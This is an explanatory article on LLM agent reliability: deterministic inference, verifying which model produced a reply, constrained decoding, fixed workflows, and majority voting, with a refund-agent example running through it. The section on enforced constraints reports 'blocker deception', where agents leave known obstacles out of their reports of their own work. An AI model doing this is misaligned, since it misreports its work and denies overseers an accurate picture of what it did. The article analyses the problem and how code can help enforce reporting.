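The two research groups disagree about how fast LLM-42 is when every request needs a repeatable reply. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. Zhao and colleagues also found that it discarded 18–45% of tokens on three Qwen models, whereas Gond and colleagues found that it recomputed at most 11% in large batch runs on Llama. The groups used different models and conditions, and each compared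 its own system with a competitor's.

### Deterministic modes that still vary

Whether a deterministic mode works can depend on the model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM and SGLang on an H200 GPU by comparing, bit for bit, the scores a model gave to every possible next token. The tests varied the batch, how the software divided long prompts, and whether it reused stored results from an earlier request. They also checked whether the scores stayed the same when the software read a reply back as part of a prompt.

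With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, all four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang had mismatches in every category. One vLLM configuration matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and in none of the 90 that divided prompts differently. A mismatch in scores may not change the reply, and the researchers say it is not necessarily a bug. But an operator who needs exact repeatability cannot assume that a setting provides it just because it is called "deterministic" or "batch-invariant".

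The researchers' own program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also used a proof checker to show that Vosti's scheduling and stored results cannot change a reply, assuming the compiler and hardware behave as specified. Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than standard vLLM or SGLang.

All these guarantees apply to a fixed configuration, including the hardware. Changing the type of GPU, the version of a kernel or the number of GPUs the model is divided among can change the rounding. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses the last of these.

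### Replaying incidents and testing changes

Repeatable replies make incidents easier to investigate. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay $4,000 on a $40 order. If the trace preserves the exact inputs, tool results, seed and configuration, staff can rerun the request and get $4,000 again. They can then remove one sentence of the prompt at a time until the error disappears. Without repeatability, the first rerun might give $40, and they would learn little from it.

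The original run has to be deterministic too. This limits the savings from LLM-42, which lets the operator choose which requests get a deterministic reply. Nobody knows in advance which refund will go wrong, so the retailer would have to choose deterministic replies for every refund request.

Repeatable outputs also help with regression tests, which check whether a change has broken anything that used to work. Without repeatable outputs, if the retailer edits its prompt and sees 30 changed results, as many as differed between the two rounds of *CRM-Agent-Bench*, it cannot tell how many the edit caused. With deterministic inference and fixed tool results, rerunning the old prompt would change nothing, so the edit must have caused all 30. Some could still be near-ties that any edit would have changed. Running the tests with several seeds at a temperature above zero would help identify those.

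Much of the demand for reproducible outputs comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on its own scored outputs. The program that generates the outputs and the one that trains the model may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. In He's experiment, training collapsed partway through unless he corrected for the difference or eliminated it. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) reports that aligning the two programs added 25% overhead when training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on eight H100s.

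### Checking which model produced a reply

A customer who pays for one model may receive another, or a degraded version of it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 scored only 61–72% on a rough measure of how closely their tool use matched a reference version's. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

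If inference is deterministic and the checker has the same model, software and hardware, the check is simple: rerun the request and compare. Otherwise the checker has to allow for rounding. Karvonen and colleagues feed the logged reply through a trusted copy of the model, using the same seed, and calculate a gap for each token:

gap = (ℓᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (ℓ_c + T × g_c)

Here v is the token the trusted copy would have chosen and c is the one in the log. The gap is zero when the two match, which was true of more than 98% of tokens. A gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding, while frequent gaps of 3 would suggest a different model or different settings. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares this average with averages from runs known to be correct.

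Within 300 tokens, this method almost perfectly detected 4-bit quantisation, which saves money by storing a model's numbers less precisely. It was less reliable at detecting small changes. For example, when the acceptable runs of one Qwen model included two types of GPU, a temperature of 1.1 was hard to distinguish from 1.0.

The checker needs a copy of the model, which customers of closed models don't have. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the supplier publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and commit to the scores behind each reply, so that an auditor can check them later. The supplier would have to store about 1 KB per token. Cryptography can also prove that a reply came from a particular model without revealing the model, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to compute the proof for 2,000 tokens, plus 23 days of preparation.

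### What repeatability does not fix

A deterministic system can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues note that a program that always returned the same meaningless token would meet their definition of determinism. If the refund agent wrongly refuses the customer with the faulty kettle, a check against a trusted copy of the model would only confirm that the refusal came from the right model.

Repeatability also applies only to identical inputs. If an agent counts the 30 days from purchase in some runs and from delivery in others, deterministic inference would make it give the same answer every time to the same message. But a customer who described a similar lamp in different words might get the other answer, so the share of such customers who receive a wrong decision could stay about the same. In Yorke's study, changing the configuration altered more labels than rerunning it did, and deterministic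 inference would remove only the changes from rerunning.

Tools and data change as well. If the order system reports a parcel as "in transit" on Monday and "delivered" on Tuesday, the agent gets a different input and may correctly make a different decision.

### What commercial services offer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not guarantee repeatable replies. OpenAI lets customers set a seed in one of its interfaces, but its *Advanced usage* describes the outputs as "(mostly) deterministic". It also returns a code that changes when the company alters its systems. Microsoft's *reproducible output*, which covers OpenAI's models on Azure, warns that replies can vary even when both the seed and the code are the same. Customers may also lose the seed. A user on OpenAI's forum reported in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the company had marked it as deprecated and left it out of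 the newer Responses interface.

Anthropic has gone further in removing such settings. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a customer sets, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can reject requests that include a temperature, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). When customers could still set the temperature to zero, Anthropic's documentation warned that even this would not make results fully deterministic, as quoted in *Understanding why deterministic output from LLMs is nearly impossible* by Unstract, a software vendor. Unstract describes Google's position as similar.

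In *predictable outputs*, Cohere makes the stronger promise that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, although updates to the model may change them.

A retailer that needs to reproduce outputs exactly can run an open model on its own machines. According to vLLM's *batch invariance*, the software's batch-invariant mode works on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors. Given the mismatches with Gemma, the retailer would have to test its own combination of model, software and hardware, and repeat the test after each update.

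## Fixed output formats and fixed workflows

Customers seldom send identical messages, so even a deterministic refund agent will word its replies in many ways. One reply begins "Approved" and another "We've gone ahead with your refund", and the payment program has to recognize both as approvals. Engineers can prevent this variation with constrained decoding, which limits the text a model can generate. They can also put the agent in a fixed workflow, where ordinary code sets the order of the steps and the model performs only some of them.

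### How constrained decoding works

An engineer first writes a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields in a reply and the values each can have. The usual format is JSON, which puts field names and values between braces. Suppose the refund schema has three fields:

- `decision` is "approve", "deny" or "pending", and "pending" sends the case to staff.
- `amount` is a whole number of dollars with up to four digits.
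- `reason` is one of a short list of codes, such as "within_30_days".

Software then converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that produces every valid reply and no others. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes this conversion for a collection of 9,558 schemas. A group of fixed fields becomes a chain of rules, a list becomes a rule that can repeat itself, and a choice becomes a set of alternatives. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that Outlines, a widely used tool, instead compiles the schema into a finite-state machine, a map of states and the permitted moves between them. With either method, the software can work out at any point which tokens may come next.

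| Text so far | What can come next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The opening brace and the name of the first field |
| `{"decision": "` | `approve`, `deny` or `pending` |
| `{"decision": "approve", "amount": ` | A digit |
| `{"decision": "approve", "amount": 40` | Another digit, or the comma after the number |
| `{"decision": "approve", "amount": 40, "reason": "` | One of the reason codes |

The model calculates a probability for every token as usual. The software sets the probability of each invalid token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the rule as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

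p_constrained(token) ∝ p(token) × 1[token is valid]

The last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other. Suppose that at the `decision` field the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.50, "deny" 0.10 and "pending" 0.05, with the remaining 0.35 spread over invalid openings such as "Sure". The software removes those invalid openings and divides the other probabilities by 0.65, which gives 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08. The model still draws from these at random, so two valid runs can reach opposite decisions.

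Checking one token at a time can also distort the result, because many tokens are only parts of words. Suppose the model is most likely to write "partial", which the schema does not include. It gives the token "p" a probability of 0.6 and "approve" 0.4. The software allows "p" because "pending" also starts with it. After "p", the model gives "artial" 0.99 and "ending" 0.01, but the software removes "artial", so 60% of replies are "pending", even though the model gave that whole word a probability of only 0.006. Sampling from the complete valid words instead would give "approve" 98.5% of the time (0.4/0.406). According to Lee and colleagues, sampling exactly from the complete valid replies is intractable, so methods that aim for this approximate it.

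### Valid replies with wrong values

A reply that approves $4,000 for a $40 order satisfies the refund schema, and so does the agent's refusal to the customer with the faulty kettle. The retailer could prevent the wrong amount by looking up the order first and building a schema for each request, in which `amount` can only be 0 or, for this order, 40. This works because ordinary code can read the price from the order record. The record doesn't show whether the kettle is faulty, so the new schema would still allow the refusal.

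A badly designed schema can even create errors. Suppose the retailer leaves out "pending", and a customer forgets to say when a parcel arrived. The model gives a probability of 0.90 to asking for the date, 0.06 to "approve" and 0.04 to "deny". Once the software removes the option to ask, the agent approves 60% of such requests and denies 40%. The payment program receives a correctly formatted decision each time, with no indication that the choice was almost random.

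A schema helps more when a model would otherwise often get the format wrong. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested models on extracting data from documents into complex schemas. When the schema was only in the prompt, stray commas and cut-off JSON accounted for 39% of the errors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a constrained mode that should in principle prevent these errors, but each supports only some features of the schema language and rejects schemas that use others. Even when the schema was accepted and the output was valid, the extracted values were sometimes less accurate than when the schema was only in the prompt. The paper concludes that constrained modes cannot yet reliably replace prompt instructions for large or deeply nested schemas.

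*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that, on 100 tasks, models did better with a general JSON grammar than with no constraint, and better still with a grammar built from each task's own schema. The researchers excluded one task because its reference answer was a copy of the schema, which is valid JSON but not the right answer.

Other tests measure format and accuracy separately. *STAGE* (2026) used Qwen3-4B, a small open model that already produced readable JSON almost every time. Adding a grammar made its output match the schema more often but did not make the values more accurate. Training the model for the task, without a grammar, raised the accuracy of the values by 22 points and the share of completely correct replies by 36 points. Adding a grammar to the trained model then lowered the accuracy of the values by two points. According to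 the paper, the grammar could only remove tokens that the trained model would have used correctly.

The harm can be much larger. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constrained decoding helped weaker models, but the first-attempt accuracy of one large model, Hermes-4-405B, fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. A retailer that measured only the share of valid replies would have missed the drop. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores the values separately from schema compliance.

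### Whether a required format makes models reason worse

Lee and colleagues define the format tax as a model's performance in free text minus its performance in a required format. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing, using JSON and three other formats. Each of the six open-weight models lost accuracy on average. Across 144 combinations of open-weight model, reasoning test, format and decoding method, accuracy fell significantly in 72 and rose significantly in four.

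Most of the loss came from asking for the format in the prompt, which lowered the open models' scores by 3.9 points on average. Adding constrained decoding, which removes tokens that would break the format, lowered them by about 1.6 more, so better constrained decoding can recover only a minor part of the loss. Omitting the request did not solve the problem, because the models produced incoherent text when given a grammar that the prompt didn't explain.

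Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format, and often did better. One of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points in mathematics when OpenAI's software enforced XML output, but gained two points with enforced JSON. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that such results should be attributed to the whole combination of model, prompt, decoding method, schema and checking software.

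In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found much larger losses in some commercial models. Fan gave four models 100 of the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark. In one condition, the models reasoned in free text. In another, they had to fill in a long JSON form as they worked, with fields for their understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each checked step and the answer. In a third, they reasoned in free text and then put the solution into JSON.

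| Model | Free text | JSON while reasoning | Free text, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

Longer instructions explain only a small part of Haiku's loss of accuracy. When Fan asked for the same detailed analysis in ordinary prose, Haiku got 80.7% right, compared with 52.5% in matching runs with JSON. Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished the form, so a higher limit should help. But GPT-4o-mini's loss remained when Fan gave it four times as many tokens. Fan concludes that reasoning and formatting compete for a model's limited capacity, and that only models with capacity to spare can do both.

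The two studies disagree about Haiku 4.5, which did worse at mathematics with Fan's form but slightly better with JSON in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The length of Fan's form and the token limit are more plausible explanations than the difficulty of the problems, since Haiku got about 90% right in free text in both studies. Fan attributes Haiku's result to a lack of spare capacity, but nobody could have measured that beforehand from its accuracy in free text, because Sonnet was almost equally accurate and did not do worse with the form.

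Other evidence suggests that format often makes no difference. Fan cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, and in his own tests on primary-school word problems, JSON changed accuracy by at most four points. On the harder problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a net loss of seven problems out of 133. AI companies have since released stronger models, which may lose accuracy only on problems harder than AIME's. Deciding whether a lamp came back within 30 days is closer to the word problems than to AIME, so the retailer probably loses little accuracy by requiring JSON, though it could lose more on a complaint that depends on consumer law.

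Both studies recommend letting the model reason before it formats. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. In the writing test by Lee and colleagues, asking for LaTeX, a typesetting format, lowered the score of the open model Qwen3-32B by 6.8 points, but by only 0.5 when a second call did the formatting. The second call adds delay and expense and can introduce copying errors. Alternatively, the grammar can include a section for free reasoning before the restricted answer, as in CRANE, a method that Fan describes. For the refund schema, a simple change would be to add a free-text explanation before `decision`.

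Enforcing a format also removes a possible warning sign of faulty reasoning. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned wrongly too, so their system discards such replies and asks again. With constrained decoding, the same faulty reasoning would produce valid JSON, leaving no format error to detect.

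### Fixed workflows compared with agents that choose their own steps

A self-directed agent decides after each result which tool to use next and when to stop. In a fixed workflow, a program makes those choices. The retailer's workflow could run as follows:

1. Code looks up the order and retrieves the current refund policy.
2. The model reads the customer's message and picks the reason for the return from a list: faulty, changed mind, late delivery or something else.
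3. Code counts the days since delivery and applies the policy.
4. Code pays the price of the order, refuses the refund or sends the case to staff.
5. The model writes the reply.

When the model performed all five steps and got each right 99.8% of the time, the retailer had about 100 wrong results in 10,000. If the model performs only two steps and code performs the other three correctly, 0.998² ≈ 99.6% of results are right, which leaves about 40 wrong. The code adds no random variation, but a bug in the date calculation would affect every customer in the same way.

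The workflow is also easier to test. An agent that can choose among four tools at each of ten steps has about a million possible sequences (4¹⁰), while a tester can try every branch of the refund workflow in an afternoon. The workflow also costs less to run, because a self-directed agent normally processes the whole history again at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, ten steps require 55,000 tokens of input, compared with 4,000 for two separate calls of 2,000 tokens each. Suppliers often charge less for repeated text, so the price gap is smaller than the token gap.

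In exchange, the retailer gives up the ability to handle requests the programmer did not foresee. A customer may want to return one of three mugs, swap another for a different colour and have the replacement sent to a new address. A self-directed agent with the right tools might manage this, but the workflow has no branch for it. At best, the model classifies the request as "something else" and the workflow passes it to staff. If the model picks "changed mind" instead, the code will refund all three mugs.

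Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how well the agent handles unusual requests. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 monthly requests are unusual, a wrong decision costs $40, and staff can settle a case correctly for $5. The workflow gets 0.4% of the 9,000 ordinary requests wrong, which costs $1,440, and staff handle the unusual ones for $5,000, for a total of $6,440. The self-directed agent gets 1% of the ordinary requests wrong, which costs $3,600. If it also gets 20% of the unusual ones wrong, its total is $11,600. At 5%, its total is $5,600 and it is cheaper than the workflow. The two cost the same at an error rate of about 7% on unusual requests, so a better model could reverse the retailer's choice even if the workflow stayed the same.

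Fan ran a controlled test of forcing a model to answer through a tool call, as workflows often do. GPT-4o-mini got 60% of the hard mathematics problems right in free text. When forced to use the tool, it filled in the tool's fields without reasoning first and got 10% right. When it could choose, it got 57% right but used the tool on only eight problems out of 100. A payment program waiting for the tool call would have received nothing for the other 92. A workflow can avoid both problems by letting the model reason freely in one step and submit the result in a later one.

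Meyerson and colleagues divided the work much further, splitting a puzzle into more than a million steps and taking a vote among model replies at each one. They assumed the steps were already defined, but no one can define them in advance for every refund dispute.

### How common fixed workflows are

Companies that deployed agents in 2025 mostly chose predictable designs. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed practitioners about 86 other such systems. Sixteen of the 20 teams used predefined workflows. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risks. It works on its own within each step but cannot change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, and that team ran the agent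 in an isolated environment with rigorous automated checks on the results.

In the survey, 68% of the systems carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% carried out fewer than five. The teams said that they wanted control and expert oversight, and that an agent's planning was hard to predict. One company also let its agent for investigating software incidents read the live system but not change it, so the agent wrote bug reports for engineers. Agents that dealt with outside customers had particularly tight restrictions, such as fixed sequences of actions and required human approval at critical steps.

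These results show what successful teams chose, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of failure rates. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal benchmark for their agent, so few could have measured what the workflow contributed. The researchers did not interview teams whose agents never reached users, and some of those teams may also have used workflows. Most of the teams were in the Americas, and many survey respondents probably came from the researchers' own networks. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as estimates of how common each practice is.

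Practice may also have changed since the interviews, when teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. A later survey of 80 people who build software-engineering agents, *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), found that most (55%) had worked on agents for specific tasks, while 36% had worked on general-purpose ones. However, an agent built for a specific task can still choose its own steps.

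A fixed workflow also does not protect a team from changes in the model. Some of the teams interviewed in 2025 found that a newer model broke their agent because they had fitted the prompts and tests to the old model's behaviour. These teams kept the old model running alongside the new one.

### Enforced constraints and written instructions

The interviewed teams limited their agents partly through prompts and partly through the tools they provided. The retailer's agent cannot pay anyone if it has no payment tool, but if it has one, a prompt that forbids paying more than the price of the order only makes overpayments less likely. If that instruction cut overpayments from one in 1,000 requests to one in 10,000, a retailer with 10,000 independent requests a month would still have a 63% chance of at least one overpayment each month (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

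Some requirements are hard to enforce. A developer can instruct an agent to report every obstacle, for example, but the agent can still leave one out. It might fail to find a file it needed and not mention this in its report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this problem "blocker deception". GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the system card overview relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

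Code could enforce part of the same requirement. When a tool returns "file not found", the surrounding program can attach that error to the final report, whatever the model writes. A schema with a required `obstacles` field would be a weaker check, since the model could fill it with "none" and still produce a valid report.

Pan, Hong and Xie recommend starting with a written procedure for the agent's role that covers the tools and targets it may use, the actions it must not take, when it should stop or ask for help, and which results it has to verify. Engineers then turn the procedure into permissions and policy gates. This is straightforward for a spending limit or a missing file, but much harder for a problem that no tool detects, such as a file that opens normally but contains last year's prices. The program records a successful read, so the user will learn about the problem only if the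 model detects and reports it.

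## Repeating a task and taking a vote

Ordinary code cannot take over every step of a refund decision, because something has to interpret the customer's message. To reduce mistakes in that step, the retailer can run the model several times and keep the most common answer. This only works if the runs can differ, so a retailer with deterministic inference would need to vary the seed (at a temperature above zero), the wording of the prompt or the model.

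### When a majority is right more often than one run

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and its runs are independent. A majority of three is right if all three runs are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The sum is 3p² − 2p³, or 97.2% when p is 0.9. With five runs, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

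P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.9 this comes to 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991. System A, which is right 90% of the time on every task, would therefore make about 86 mistakes in 10,000 tasks instead of 1,000. System B always fails on the same 10% of tasks, so all five votes on those tasks are wrong and it still makes 1,000 mistakes.

The general result is Condorcet's jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives its two conditions, which are that the voters are independent and that each is right more often than chance. If both hold, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

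Voting makes a model less accurate on questions it usually gets wrong. An agent that counts the 30 days correctly in seven runs out of ten would be right in 84% of five-run votes, but one that does so in three runs out of ten would be right in only 16%. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that taking the most common answer lowered accuracy on AIME problems from 2025 from 70.0% to 56.7%. The paper attributes the loss to hard problems that the model got right in fewer than half of its attempts. If the test used all 30 of that year's problems, the difference is only four problems, so chance may explain part of it. Voting also gained only two points on a set of programming tasks, because correct programs can take many forms, which splits the votes for them.

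The benefit therefore depends on how a model's failures are spread across tasks. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's failures on the computer tasks came from six tasks that it never passed, so a five-run vote would raise its success rate only from 87.2% to 88%. GPT-6.2 Astra varied much more on the simulated workplace tasks, where the published rates imply that a three-run vote would raise its score from 68.2% to about 71%. Even that gain assumes that the operator can wait until the work is finished to vote. An agent cannot take back an offer of replacement airtime to an advertiser, for example, so the operator would have to hold the vote before the agent sends the message.

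### How large a lead to wait for

Five runs are more than an easy question needs and may be too few for a hard one. An operator can instead keep sampling until one answer has a clear lead.

Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and the first has a votes and the second b. If the first is correct, the probability of those votes is proportional to pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ. If the second is correct, it is proportional to pᵇ(1 − p)ᵃ. Dividing one by the other gives odds of (p/(1 − p))ᵃ⁻ᵇ in favour of the first answer, so only the lead matters. With p = 0.9, a score of 3–0 is exactly as convincing as 8–5. Writing k for the lead, the probability that the leading answer is right is:

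P(leader right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) uses the same formula to show that an average can mislead. A panel of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time is right in 93.8% of votes, but when it splits 8–6, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time. A retailer could send such close votes to its staff.

Waiting for a lead also saves runs. With p = 0.9, stopping as soon as one answer leads by three takes 3.7 runs on average and is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.1% for a fixed five runs. But the formula assumes that p is the same for every question. On a question that System B always gets wrong, the wrong answer leads 3–0 after three runs and is accepted.

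### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues, from Cognizant's AI laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin, used this stopping rule in a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) cites earlier tests by Apple in which reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution failed completely beyond about eight disks.

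MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replies with the next move and the position it leads to. The software resends the same prompt until one reply has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next call. It discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.

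If errors are independent and each step has one likely wrong answer, the chance of finishing s steps without a mistake is:

P(all steps right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

Suppose the model is right 99% of the time on each step. With k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, so the chance of completing all 1,048,575 is about 34%. With k = 4, it goes wrong about once in 96 million steps, and the chance is about 99%. Raising k, the required lead, by one vote makes an error 99 times rarer, so the k needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

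Each step needs roughly k/(2p − 1) replies, or about four in this example. Splitting the task into single moves keeps this number low. If each call produced 1,000 moves, two replies would count as the same vote only if all 1,000 matched, and with p = 0.99 nearly every reply would contain a mistake. By the researchers' formula, the whole task would then cost on the order of 20,000 times as much.

For the full run, the researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. It made an error in roughly one of every 1,000 steps, so a single pass through the puzzle would have produced about 1,000 mistakes. They aimed for a 95% chance of success, which k = 3 provides for any error rate up to about 0.36%, and sampled at least three replies per step, or more than 3.1 million in total. Even at 256 tokens each, the length of one of the shortest replies,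 that is about 800 million output tokens. The researchers had projected the cost for several models, and GPT-4.1 mini was by far the cheapest of the proprietary ones, saving thousands of dollars. A smaller OpenAI model cost less per token but made too many mistakes.

MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. Most steps needed only three votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. In the wrong replies, the model misread the list of disks on one peg and took the bottom disk for the top one. It proposed the same illegal move each time but wrote the resulting position in two ways, which split the wrong votes between two candidates.

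That step shows that the errors were not fully independent. The researchers looked for similar steps by counting those on which the first two replies were both wrong. If errors were independent, they would have expected one or two at most. They found far more when they accepted long replies and repaired bad formatting, and fewer when they discarded long or badly formatted replies. About 10% of replies longer than 700 tokens were wrong. Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they were concentrated on particular steps, where a vote could have gone wrong.

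### A known algorithm and a given plan

A few lines of ordinary code solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, so one objection is that nobody needs a language model for it. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they chose the puzzle to test whether a system of models can carry out a very long task. Another objection is that most real work tolerates a few errors. They reply that aiming for zero errors exposes rare kinds of failure that would otherwise go unnoticed, and that some safety-critical systems cannot tolerate any.

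The researchers also gave the model the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and make the only other legal move in between. They did this to measure how well a model follows clear instructions, separately from how well it plans. Cognizant describes MAKER as carrying out a known plan and names planning as the next step.

These replies defend the experiment fairly, but they limit how far its results apply to other work. Each move has one right answer, the model has all the information it needs, and software can tell immediately whether two answers match. The most similar steps in the refund process are looking up the order and counting the days, which the retailer can leave to ordinary code. Voting could still help with steps that require reading but have a clear answer, such as deciding whether a customer is reporting a faulty kettle or has changed their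 mind. It would be harder to use for the wording of a reply, since no two drafts would match.

In another experiment, the model also had to find the steps. Agents split a multiplication into smaller problems, solved those and combined the results, with a vote at each stage. As the researchers required more votes, the success rate reached 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers. Like the puzzle, multiplication has a known algorithm and one right answer, so this experiment is only a small departure from it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) later fitted MAKER into a mathematical theory of agent networks but did not test the system on new tasks.

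### What shared errors do to a vote

Votes lose value when voters tend to be wrong about the same things. If ρ is the correlation between any two voters being right, then according to *Odds Law* (2026) the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with this many independent voters:

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, fifteen voters are equivalent to 2.9 independent ones, and adding more voters can never raise that figure above 3.3. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives the same kind of figure for a panel of AI models that judged other text. By this formula, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones if their correlation is about 0.44.

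*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which examines trading advice from three language models, uses one model of correlation to show how a majority vote becomes less accurate as voters' errors become more correlated. If each of three voters is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³ when their errors are independent, but only p when the voters are identical. For voters who are right 90% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 97.2% to 90%. At a correlation of 0.3 it is 92.7%, so more than half of the gain from voting is lost.

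Correlation alone does not determine the result, however. *Odds Law* proves that as voters are added, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of tasks on which a voter is more likely to be wrong than right. That share is zero for System A and 10% for System B. It is also zero for a system that is always right on half of its tasks and right 80% of the time on the others. That system's voters are correlated, because they are all less accurate on the same half, but adding enough of them would still bring the chance of a wrong majority close to zero.

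### Programs written independently

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote on their outputs. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, based on radar points, and ran all the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed together far more often than independence allowed. Eckhardt and Lee had already offered an explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their reasoning to AI models that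 write code and AI models that check it:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails) + covariance

Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on one input in 10,000. If instead all the failures fall on a hard 5% of inputs, where each program fails 20% of the time, both fail on 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2% of inputs, which is 20 times as often. The covariance can also be negative, which makes joint failures rarer than if the failures were unrelated. Littlewood and Miller showed that this can happen when teams deliberately use different methods and the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

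### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. The researchers gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models between them, and asked each model for three programs, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

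Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The programs averaged 387.44 failures each, but one program had 10,469, more than half of the total. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115.36 expected if failures had been independent.

Nearly all of these shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the program's conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. With a limit of 8, a faulty program would wrongly report that the points don't fit. Some other failures came from the specification, which did not define how to measure an angle.

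Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 to 130.99, and 68% of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at the average rate p, a group would have failed with probability about 3p², or roughly 0.45 times in a million inputs. Voting cut failures by a factor of about three, but would have cut them by a factor of more than 800 if the failures had been independent.

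The published counts show why voting did not prevent more failures. They are consistent with about 18 programs sharing the geometry mistake and failing on the same 419 inputs. In any trio that includes at least two of these programs, the vote fails on all 419. There are 5,406 such trios, and they account for almost every failure that remained after voting.

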